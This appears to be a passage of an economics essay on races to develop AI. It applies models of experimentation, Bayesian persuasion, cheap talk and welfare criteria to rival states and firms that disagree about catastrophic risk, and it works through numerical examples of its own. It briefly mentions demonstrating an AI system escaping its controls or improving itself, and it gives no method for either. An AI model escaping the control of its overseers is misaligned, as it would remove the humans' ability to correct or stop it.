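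Players may also differ in how much they need the new option. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) gave two players safe arms with different payoffs. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player stops experimenting at a fixed belief, and the player with the better safe arm experiments less. They suggest this may explain why innovations often come from startups instead of market leaders. A government content with its present position might similarly leave the first trials to a rival with more to gain.

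However, none of these players loses when another succeeds. In a race, a state that waits for its rival to show whether the technology works may find out only when the rival wins.

### When failure brings the news

Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, modeled bad news instead of good news. Their players choose between an old machine with known running costs and a new one that may be prone to expensive failures. For example, after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. In the simplest version of the model, a good machine never fails, so the first breakdown proves that the machine is bad. A period without breakdowns makes the players more confident in the new machine, whereas a period without news makes them less confident in the good-news models.

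Suppose the old machine costs 1 a year, and a bad new one fails once every two years on average, costing 8 each time. The discount rate is again 10 per cent. The table shows the highest probability of the new machine being bad at which a player would still be willing to try it (own calculation from their formulas).

| Situation | Highest chance of a bad machine at which anyone tries it |
|---|---|
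| One player who can never switch back | 25% |
| One player who can switch back after a failure | 67% |
| Two players acting separately | 71% |
| Two players cooperating | 79% |

Two players acting separately still use the machine less than they would if they cooperated, but more than one player would alone. A period without bad news makes everyone more confident, so the others use the machine more, and whoever went first then benefits from their experience. Keller and Rady call this an encouragement effect. It is absent from the earlier model, where a successful pioneer already knows everything the others could find out.

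The two players in this example would sometimes turn down free evidence about the danger. When they put the chance of a bad machine between 38 and 71 per cent, each uses the new machine part of the time. In that range, evidence that shifted their beliefs only slightly would hurt each player more, by changing the other's behaviour, than it would help.

The first two rows of the table show why a catastrophe differs from a breakdown. A player accepts a 67 per cent chance that the machine is bad only because the player can switch back after a failure. After a catastrophe that ends the game, nobody can use what the failure revealed, so a player's willingness to try the machine should be closer to that of someone who can never switch back.

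States also have less opportunity to free-ride when the risk is a catastrophe. A state gains from watching its rival's trial if the trial is informative and a failure would hurt only the rival, as with a local accident. With loss of control, one of these conditions fails in each case. In Case 1, a lone trial is uninformative because a lone racer is safe in any event. In Case 2, a failure ruins the watching state as well.

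Smaller accidents could still be valuable evidence about the larger danger. Suppose that minor accidents happen 0.5 times a year with a dangerous technology and 0.1 times a year with a safe one. A single accident then multiplies the odds of danger by five, raising A's belief from 0.30 to 0.68 and B's from 0.05 to 0.21. B's belief would now exceed its thresholds in both cases, so B would no longer race whatever A did. Four years without an accident would undo this effect (own calculation). Tan, however, doubts that limited disasters would slow the race. B could also blame the accident on carelessness, especially if it happened in A's laboratories, and would then learn much less from it.

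### Waiting to understand a technology

States can also learn through research, without using the technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge rises at random through three levels. At the first two levels, a state can deploy either the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The most capable version offers a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the third level, a state can deploy without any risk of failure or disaster.

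Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −e, where e is again the enmity between the states, about 0.18 in the standing example. Suppose two equally advanced states have reached the second level and are waiting for the third. Each expects to win half the time, so waiting is worth −e/2. Now suppose one state deploys the weaker version early. Let x be the chance that this ends the race, by victory or by disaster, and d the chance that it causes a disaster. Deploying early reduces the state's expected loss from the race by xe/2 but adds an expected loss of d from disaster. Both states can therefore keep waiting as long as d is at least xe/2.

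If x is one half in the standing example, waiting is stable only if both states put d at 4.5 per cent or more. Stafford and colleagues give the two states the same d, but if A put it at 6 per cent and B at 1 per cent, A would be willing to wait and B would not. If further knowledge came slowly, A would do better by deploying early too, because waiting would not stop B's attempts. By A's estimate, deploying early is worth −0.20 and waiting −0.28 (own calculation). The less worried state again determines how soon both deploy, which shortens the period in which both could have learned.

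Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with e at 0.3, both states deploy their most capable version at every stage if the risk of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind may wait. Above 20 per cent, the leader may wait too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Lowering the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the states would start taking a risk they had refused. Lowering it further would then reduce the danger. When enmity is higher, states are already willing to deploy dangerous versions, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

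The effect of a close race also depends on enmity. A laggard that hates losing, and whose technology has a fair chance of working, may deploy a version it barely understands. Catching up would reduce the danger, because it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. But a laggard that minds losing less, or has little chance of winning, waits to deploy, so the danger rises if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a laggard or hinder a leader, since reducing the enmity may work better.

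### Why faster progress can justify slower use

A society without a rival would have more freedom to wait. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly society should adopt a technology when it can learn about the risks of misuse over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. They also find that faster technological growth should slow adoption if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

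A two-year example shows how this can happen. Suppose that using a technology is worth 1 this year and G next year. If it is dangerous, it will do damage worth 5G next year, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. A society that waits a year finds out whether the technology is dangerous and adopts it only if it is safe. Waiting gives up 1 this year but avoids a net loss of 4G if the technology is dangerous. Waiting is therefore better for A, who puts the probability of danger at 0.30, if G is above 0.83, and for B, who puts it at 0.05, only if G is above 5 (own calculation). If G is 3, A should wait and B should adopt now, but if G is 6, both should wait.

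Acemoglu and Lensman justify the link between productivity and damage by citing experts' fears that misuse or an existential risk would do more harm if the technology were more capable. Gans (2024) describes their reason for delay as a precautionary motive. But companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology at the wrong pace, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that regulation that treats every sector alike helps but doesn't generally solve the problem. Competition between states would make the problem worse, because if B adopts now and A waits a year, A could lose the race as well as a year's benefits.

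### Keeping pace with safety research

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

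Each firm continuously chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster arrives) stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Pacing means developing at speed g, along the threshold.

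The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value as the real, changing hazard does. There are three regions. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
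| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

The limits are easiest to understand when the hazard is constant. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than that, both prefer to race, so they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, although the public might want them to slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is higher than that, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the limits, each firm prefers pacing only if the other paces too, as in an assurance game.

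Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model because it raises the speed at which firms can develop without risk, so a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. Stafford and colleagues found that better safety could backfire, because in their model it made dangerous versions more attractive. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms may race even when the hazard is high, because a pause would leave them exposed for a long time while safety caught up.

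Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's work becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Above the upper limit, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, and below the lower limit they can't sustain it at all. Between the two limits, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. In the example, with a discount rate of 3 per unit of time, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 0.09 units at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.27 at 0.75 and 0.61 at 0.9 (own calculation from their formula). Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal work.

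The firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that A estimated it at 1.2 and B at 0.2, so that A thought only pacing could last and B thought only racing could. Fudenberg and Koh prove nothing about this case, but part of their reasoning seems to carry over. A firm that estimates the hazard to be below the lower limit prefers racing forever to pacing forever, whatever its rival does. This preference depends only on the firm's own estimate, so B would race. If the two firms were level, A would probably race as well, because B would set the frontier if A slowed down, and the danger would be no lower. If A were ahead, it could delay the danger for a while by pacing until B caught up.

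The outlook would be better if B put the hazard at 0.7. Both firms could then accept pacing. A's greater fear might also help, because whenever A was ahead it would no longer want to race regardless of what B did. This too is unproved, but it suggests that whether pacing is possible depends on the lower estimate, while the higher one can make perpetual racing unstable.

Pacing alone would not resolve the disagreement. Firms that stay at the safety threshold face no hazard, so years without a catastrophe would be equally likely whether the hazard above the threshold is 0.2 or 1.2. A could therefore go on thinking that caution had saved both firms, while B still thought it unnecessary.

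## Can one side persuade the other that the danger is greater?

State A could arrange a test of the technology instead of waiting for experience to settle the disagreement. The most accurate test available would inform B best. But A wants B to slow down, and a test that often gives false alarms may serve that purpose better, even if B knows exactly how the test works.

### Designing a test to raise the alarm

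In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses a test in advance and a receiver who sees the result and interprets it correctly. In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30 per cent chance that a defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the chance reaches 50 per cent. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor instead chooses one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60 per cent.

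The judge knows all this and still does best to convict. Probability theory requires only that the judge's average belief after the investigation equal the belief before it, and it does, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the judge would have acquitted without an investigation, so evidence that clears a defendant leaves the prosecutor no worse off.

B is in the judge's position in Case 1, where yielding averts the danger. Suppose the technology is either safe or certain to cause a catastrophe if both states race, so p is the probability that it is dangerous. B initially puts p at 0.05, and it races whatever A does as long as its estimate is below 0.10. The test most likely to raise B's estimate to 0.10 always gives an alarm if the technology is dangerous, and does so 47 per cent of the time if it is safe. B expects an alarm half the time. An alarm doubles its estimate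 to exactly 0.10, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to zero.

A expects the same test to sound the alarm 63 per cent of the time, because A thinks the technology is more likely to be dangerous. The table compares this test with two more accurate ones; all three detect every danger (own calculation).

| False alarms if the technology is safe | Chance of an alarm, by B's estimate | Chance of an alarm, by A's estimate | B's belief after an alarm | A's belief after an alarm |
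|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 50% | 63% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 21% | 25% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| None | 5% | 30% | 1 | 1 |

A also has to know B's starting belief. If B started at 0.04, an alarm from the first test would raise its belief only to 0.08, and B would still race. The economist Svetlana Kosterina studies a sender who does not know the receiver's prior and plans for the least favourable one. To make an alarm deter any B that started at 0.03 or above from racing, A would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 28 per cent, and would then expect an alarm 49 per cent of the time (own calculation).

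### Why disagreement makes persuasion more attractive

The prosecutor's method depends on a threshold. If the judge instead set a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the longest average sentence, no investigation would help, because the average belief would stay at 0.3 and the average sentence would therefore stay the same.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that one side can expect to gain from providing evidence when the two sides start from different beliefs, even if it would gain nothing with shared beliefs. Suppose B spends on safety in proportion to its estimate of the danger. If A shared B's prior of 0.05, it would expect a perfect test to leave B's belief at 0.05 on average, so A would gain nothing from the test. But A starts at 0.30, so it expects the test to reveal danger 30 per cent of the time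 and raise B's average belief to 0.30 (own calculation). Each side expects the evidence to move the other's belief towards its own on average, so each has a reason to pay for more of it.

A sender can gain from providing information even if the receiver already leans further in the desired direction than the sender does. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a bureaucrat puts more effort into a project the more valuable it seems. The project may be worth 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's estimate is 1.7 on average. The politician promoting it has a lower estimate, 1.1, and expects full disclosure to discourage the bureaucrat. But the politician can order a study that reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's estimate rises to 1.83, because the bureaucrat considers 2 much likelier than 1. The politician is 90 per cent sure that the value isn't 1.5, and so expects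 the study to raise the bureaucrat's estimate to 1.8 on average. Similarly, a government could gain from testing for one particular danger even if its rival were already more worried.

Both sides in this model agree on how likely each test result is if the technology is safe and if it is dangerous, but rivals in an AI race may not. If B thought that A's test gave false alarms for 80 per cent of safe systems instead of 47 per cent, an alarm would raise B's belief that the technology is dangerous only from 0.05 to 0.06 (own calculation). A would then have to convince B that the test was reliable before using its results to persuade B of the danger.

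### What happens after an alarm

In Case 1, if false alarms are slightly rarer than 47 per cent, an alarm raises B's belief to just above 0.10, and racing is no longer B's dominant choice. But the two states are then in a game of chicken, where B still wants to race if A yields. A is also much more afraid than B, with a belief of 0.47. If the more fearful side usually gives way, as the war of attrition suggests, A will yield as it did before.

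This makes the test with the most alarms less attractive to A than it first appears. Without any test, A yields and gets −1. If the technology proves safe, both states race without danger and A gets 0 on average. If A yields after every alarm, its expected payoff is −0.63 with the first test in the table and −0.30 with the perfect one. If B yields after every alarm, the order reverses, and A gets 0.63 with the first test and 0.30 with the perfect one (own calculation). A state should therefore want many alarms only if it expects to win the game of chicken. A perfect test also leaves both states equally afraid, which gives A a better chance of winning.

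None of this makes Case 1 safer. Without a test, A would have yielded and B would have raced alone, which carries no risk of catastrophe. After an alarm, each state might race because it expects the other to yield. B also has good reason to oppose the test, because it expects to win unopposed without one.

In Case 2, where yielding leaves the danger in place, both states should want the test. Without it, both race, which is worth −3 to A and −0.5 to B. If both hold back after an alarm and race only when the technology is safe, each gets 0. False alarms do not help A here, and they make restraint more fragile. If B puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.20 after an alarm, then as before it holds back only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that A will too. A perfect alarm would remove the need for trust, because neither state would gain by racing, whatever the other did (own calculation).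 A rival's willingness to join in testing is therefore some evidence that it believes it is in Case 2.

The test must concern the technology in general, though. Suppose the evidence persuades B that A's systems carry a risk of 0.20, while B still puts the risk from its own at 0.05. If A is racing, B then prefers racing to yielding by 1.63, up from 0.95 before it saw the evidence. If the evidence had raised B's estimate for both sides' systems to 0.20, the margin would have fallen to 0.80 (own calculation). In the first case B has Tan's saviour premium, the extra incentive to lead when a rival seems less safe. An American laboratory that published alarming results about its own models could have this effect on Beijing.

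### When the sender can say anything

A prosecutor who could hide or falsify the results would lose this advantage. In the standard model of cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender can send any message, whatever it knows, and faces no penalty for lying. Suppose A learns in secret that the technology is safe. If A tells the truth, both states race and A gets 0 on average, but if A frightens B into holding back, A can race alone and get +1. A would therefore give the same warning whether or not there was any danger, and B should ignore it.

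Crawford and Sobel predicted that a sender conveys more information when its interests are closer to the receiver's. If B could verify that A was also holding back, A would gain nothing from a false warning, because mutual restraint and a safe race are both worth 0 to A. Inspections that show what A is doing could therefore also make A's statements about the technology more believable.

Selective reporting weakens evidence almost as much as lying does. If A could secretly run the first test in the table three times and publish only an alarm, a safe technology would produce at least one alarm 85 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. If B knew this, a published alarm would raise its belief only to 0.06 (own calculation). Medical journals deal with a similar problem by requiring researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite this rule as a real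 example of a sender committing to a test.

They also show that a sender need not promise to publish every result if the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. Kamenica (2019) describes a similar equivalence. If B knows that A has run the test and would want to announce an alarm, B can treat silence as an all-clear, as long as A cannot run other tests in secret.

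Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how much commitment matters. In their game (described in detail in their 2019 working paper), a sender wants a receiver to take a particular action, while the receiver wants to match its action to a hidden fact. The sender first announces a rule for what it will say, then learns the fact and can secretly change the rule. The experimenters vary the sender's level of commitment by changing the probability that the message follows the announced rule. In some rounds the sender can lie, and in others it can only tell the truth or stay silent.

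The theory predicts that commitment has opposite effects in these two settings. A sender who can lie should convey more information when bound to its rule, because otherwise nobody would believe it. A sender who can't lie should convey less when bound, because without commitment the receiver would assume that a silent sender was hiding something unfavourable. Participants' behaviour changed in the predicted direction in both settings. But when the announced rule was fully binding, senders conveyed more information if they couldn't lie than if they could, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of this gap to senders who behaved as if they had made no commitment.

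This suggests that, in an AI race, B can rely more on evidence it can check for itself than on A's promise to report honestly. The paper also cites experiments by Jin and colleagues in which receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who disclosed nothing. A developer that wanted to look safe might therefore withhold an alarming result without arousing much suspicion. But the participants faced a simple problem with known odds and had no history of mistrust, so governments may behave differently.

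### A warning that Beijing read as a ploy

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI developers to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. CBS News reported that Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible so that they would have room to slow down.

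China's state newspapers paid more attention to these requests than to the warning. The Global Times conceded that the essay might look like a statement about safety but called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily called the companies' position a "coordinated play" to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of "fearmongering".

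The newspapers' suspicion follows the logic of cheap talk. If China slowed down while American companies kept their lead, those companies would benefit whether or not the danger was real, so the warning alone was weak evidence. But someone who sincerely feared the technology and distrusted China might have asked for the same restrictions. Amodei also wrote that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls too, and thought they could let China overtake the United States.

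Beijing was not dismissing the danger itself. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* reports that, on the day China Daily published its editorial, a Chinese standards body released a framework saying that AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and that its development might outrun human control. Amodei had cited the same process as a reason for caution. The dispute was therefore at least partly about motives and who would have to slow down. But state editorials are cheap talk, and they don't show what Chinese leaders privately believed about the risk.

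Better evidence of danger would not have answered the objection about motives. Beijing could accept all the evidence and still refuse to slow down if it thought Washington would exploit the delay. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a related problem, in which a state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to show its rival that it would not use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. If it can't, the rival may attack first.

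### Testing together

A joint test could address the dispute about the evidence and the suspicion about motives. If A and B designed it together, they would agree beforehand on what an alarm meant, and neither could choose a test that suited only itself. If they applied it to both sides' systems, an alarm would be less likely to convince B that only A's systems were unsafe.

An outside evaluator would be a weaker substitute, because it could stop a developer from falsifying results but the developer might still choose what the evaluator examined. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that tobacco companies commission third-party studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. One remedy would be to let the rival order a follow-up test. If B could follow any alarm with a perfect test, false alarms in the first test would not change what B learned in the end, so A would gain nothing from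 adding them (own calculation).

The two governments took a small step towards common tests in September when they agreed on a dialogue, though the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI" dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier to agree on what a result means, but exchanging practices does not oblige anyone to run a test or reveal what it finds.

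Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Either government could later deny it or interpret it differently, so it is closer to cheap talk than to a commitment.

Some analysts would start with more modest steps. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to engage China, and suggested low-level government talks to share detailed technical information. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Neither side would then have to believe the other's warnings, but each would reduce the risks only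 as far as it was already worried about them.

Joint testing is also difficult because evidence of danger can be evidence of capability. If A demonstrates that a system can escape its controls or improve itself, B learns how advanced A's work is and perhaps how to copy it. B might also conclude that winning is worth more than it had thought. Suppose the demonstration raised B's belief to 0.10, but also raised both the value B placed on winning and the loss it expected from defeat from 1 to 1.5. B's Case 1 threshold would then rise to 0.15, and B would still race whatever A did (own calculation).

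The testers could limit what they reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender loses nothing by using a test that only recommends an action, so A's test could report "alarm" or "no alarm" and keep the details secret. B would then have to trust whoever had seen the details. If only a very advanced system could trigger the alarm, the alarm itself could reveal that A has one, and B might try to catch up.

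## How should a race be judged when the rivals disagree about its risk?

If no test settles the disagreement, anyone who wants to judge the race has to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. Economists usually avoid this choice by using the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone affected prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Each party judges the options by its own beliefs, so the person judging the race doesn't have to pick an estimate. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

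It can therefore favour a race that lowers the rivals' combined expected value. Suppose two states each give themselves an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Both put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02, and winning, losing and catastrophe are worth +1, −1 and −10 as before. Each expects 0.98 × (0.8 − 0.2) − 0.02 × 10, or about +0.39, from racing, so both prefer the race to a mutual pause worth 0. But only one of them can win, so their estimates can't both be right. If both states' payoffs are calculated with the same probabilities of winning, the winner's gain cancels the loser's loss, and their combined expected value is 2 × 0.02 × −10, or −0.4 (own calculation).

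### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it spurious unanimity when people agree on what they want but not on why. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and people will end the old way of life. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation willing to pay for the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it, because a preference alone is not a reason and the reasons behind these preferences conflict. Those reasons don't show that the bridge is a bad idea either, so the organisation still can't conclude whether to build it.

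Everyone in the example can be rational, and so can two confident racers. The racers disagree about who will win and about whose victory would be better, and together these disagreements make both want to race. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, illustrates this with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. The same mutual optimism can prevent a bargain, as described earlier, but the problem here is that an outsider might take the failure to bargain as proof that racing suits both sides.

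Differences in taste don't raise this problem, because tastes can't be wrong. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) compares two trades that have the same mathematical form. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap. In the other, Ann and Bill bet on whether oil will cost over $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so they can't both be right.

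A judge of the race would therefore need to know why B is bold, even though A might not. Suppose AI also creates a joint gain of 4 if there is no catastrophe. If B shared A's risk estimate of 0.30 but put the harm to itself at only 1.67, their combined expected payoff from racing would be −0.7 (own calculation), and the judge could call the race a mistake. If B is bold because it puts the risk at 0.05, the judge has to deal with the disagreement about risk before judging the race.

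### Two repairs

Gilboa and colleagues keep the Pareto principle but add a condition. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if

- everyone affected prefers it, each by their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one belief about the risks that would make all of them prefer it if they all held it.

The overconfident race fails the second condition because, if both states held the same belief about who would win, at least one would expect no gain from racing. The treaty from the section on bargaining, which gave A 31 per cent of the prize and B 69 per cent, passes because both states would prefer it to a race if they both put the risk of catastrophe above 12.5 per cent, although B actually puts it at 5 per cent. That section's side bet on whether a warning sign would appear fails on its own, because any belief that made it attractive to A would make it unattractive to B. But the treaty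 and the bet together pass when compared with a race (own calculation), so the result can depend on whether the judge assesses each clause separately or the agreement as a whole.

Under this test, a judge can decline to approve the overconfident race but can't condemn it, because neither state prefers the pause. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further. They call an allocation belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, and belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every one. In a simpler version, the judge adds up the payoffs and prefers one option to another only if its total is higher at every belief in that range. Slides that Brunnermeier and colleagues prepared in 2012 describe two economists who bet $100 on what is inside a pillow, each 90 per cent sure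 of being right. To settle the bet, they have to cut the pillow open and share the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50 (own calculation). The race at the start of this section is the same kind of bet, except that the shared loss is a risk of catastrophe.

The table applies the three approaches to a choice between a race and a mutual pause. The states divide any joint gain equally, and each has an even chance of winning except in the first row (own calculation).

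| Beliefs and gains | Pareto principle | No-betting test | Belief-neutral total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 80% sure of winning, risk 0.02 | Race | No ranking | Pause |
| A at 0.30, B at 0.05 | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| A at 0.30, B at 0.05, joint gain of 4 | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| A at 0.15, B at 0.05, joint gain of 4 | Race | Race | Race |

In the standing example, which has no joint gain, both states would be better off pausing at any risk above zero. Their disagreement changes only how much better off they expect to be, so it doesn't affect the judgement. With a joint gain of 4, the total from racing is 4(1 − p) − 20p, which is −3.2 by A's estimate and +2.8 by B's. The two estimates fall on either side of the break-even risk, which is one in six. Under the belief-neutral approach, pausing would be better if the joint gain were below about 1.05 and racing would be better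 if it were above about 8.6, but the result is inconclusive in between (own calculation).

Adding up payoffs also assumes that a unit of payoff matters equally whichever state receives it. If the judge gave A's payoff three times the weight of B's in the first row, the race would have a positive total under A's belief and a negative one under B's (own calculation), so the verdict would no longer hold.

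### Which beliefs to consider

The two repairs also differ in the beliefs they allow. The belief-neutral approach of Brunnermeier and colleagues stays within the range of what the parties believe. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief, because if the parties disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and they might all be. For example, if both states put the risk at 0.05 and the joint gain were 4, the belief-neutral approach would favour the race, even if the true risk were 0.20 and the race were therefore worth −0.8 in total (own calculation).

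But allowing any belief makes the no-betting test easy to pass. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that an option could pass if someone added a possible future in which it brought everyone eternal bliss, even if everyone gave that future zero probability. This weakness matters for AI because people do describe futures in which superintelligence makes everyone rich, and a race driven by overconfidence would pass if the judge included such a future in the model.

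Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter rule that requires every party to prefer the change under each party's belief. The overconfident race fails this test because B would expect −0.79 from it under A's belief. A mutual pause in the standing example passes (own calculation).

### Why not average the two estimates?

A judge who needs an answer might use the average of 0.30 and 0.05, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. Mongin and others proved that a planner who maximises expected utility generally can't also follow the Pareto principle in every case, unless one person's beliefs or tastes prevail. As Gilboa and colleagues recount, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided this conflict in 2004 by requiring the planner to follow unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner must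 then use a weighted average of everyone's utilities and a weighted average of everyone's probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues think this suits decisions that somebody has to make for a whole group, such as whether a country should use nuclear power or go to war.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and in the example with a joint gain of 4 they determine whether the race is worthwhile. With equal weights, the risk is 0.175 and the race is worth −0.2. If A's estimate had less than 47 per cent of the weight, the race would have a positive value. If the judge instead took the geometric mean of the two sides' odds, another common way to combine estimates, the risk would be 0.13 and the race would be worth +0.87 (own calculation).

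Averaging can also lose evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and privately report the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who draws a white ball reports 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white ball. If both report 0.1, the average is 0.1, but an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even (own calculation).

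Likewise, pooling the evidence behind A's and B's estimates can give a figure higher than either (see the section on common priors). Averaging is therefore easier to defend when the rivals have already exchanged their evidence and still disagree because their priors differ. In Mongin's example, the objection disappears once the two people hear each other's reports and revise their own. Even then, both priors could be wrong. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) studies a planner who worries that people have the wrong model.

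### Tan's planner

Existing models of AI races mostly avoid these difficulties by giving everyone the same belief. Tan compares his two racing states with a planner who maximises their combined payoff. A catastrophe costs each state D, so the planner counts 2D and deploys only if the prize V exceeds

V_social = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that the system is safe. In the earlier example, with I = 0.1, π = 0.8, D = 10 and nothing for the follower, the planner would wait until V reached 5.125, compared with 2.625 for a state weighing only its own gains and losses and 0.125 for a state in competition. If V stayed at 1 and safety research advanced as before, the planner would wait at least 15.7 years, about three years longer than a state with no rival (own calculation).

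One of Tan's two proposals for raising the states' threshold to the planner's is a liability of 2D for a state whose system proves unsafe. The liability must equal the harm to both states because the shared harm cancels out of each state's choice. In the example, a liability of 20 raises the states' threshold to the planner's. Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but argues that a smaller liability would still help.

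The other is to share the prize. If the follower receives a fraction S of it, the states' threshold matches the planner's when

S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

or about 49 per cent in the example. Sharing removes the advantage of leading by making defeat less bad, while liability does so by making victory worse. At the matching threshold, each state expects exactly 0 under prize-sharing. Under liability each expects −2, so a state might still deploy at an expected loss (own calculation), which is the behaviour Tan calls the suicide region.

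The next table repeats the calculation for states that put the risk of an unsafe system at 0.30 and 0.05 (own calculation).

| | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prize at which competition makes a state deploy | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Prize at which the planner would deploy | 8.71 | 1.16 |
| Follower's share that makes the two equal | 49% | 45% |

Tan's conclusion that competition leads to premature deployment still holds when the rivals disagree about the risk. For instance, both states would deploy for a prize of 0.5, and by either estimate they shouldn't. But the size of the error depends on which estimate is used, because for prizes between 1.16 and 8.71 the states should deploy by one estimate and not by the other.

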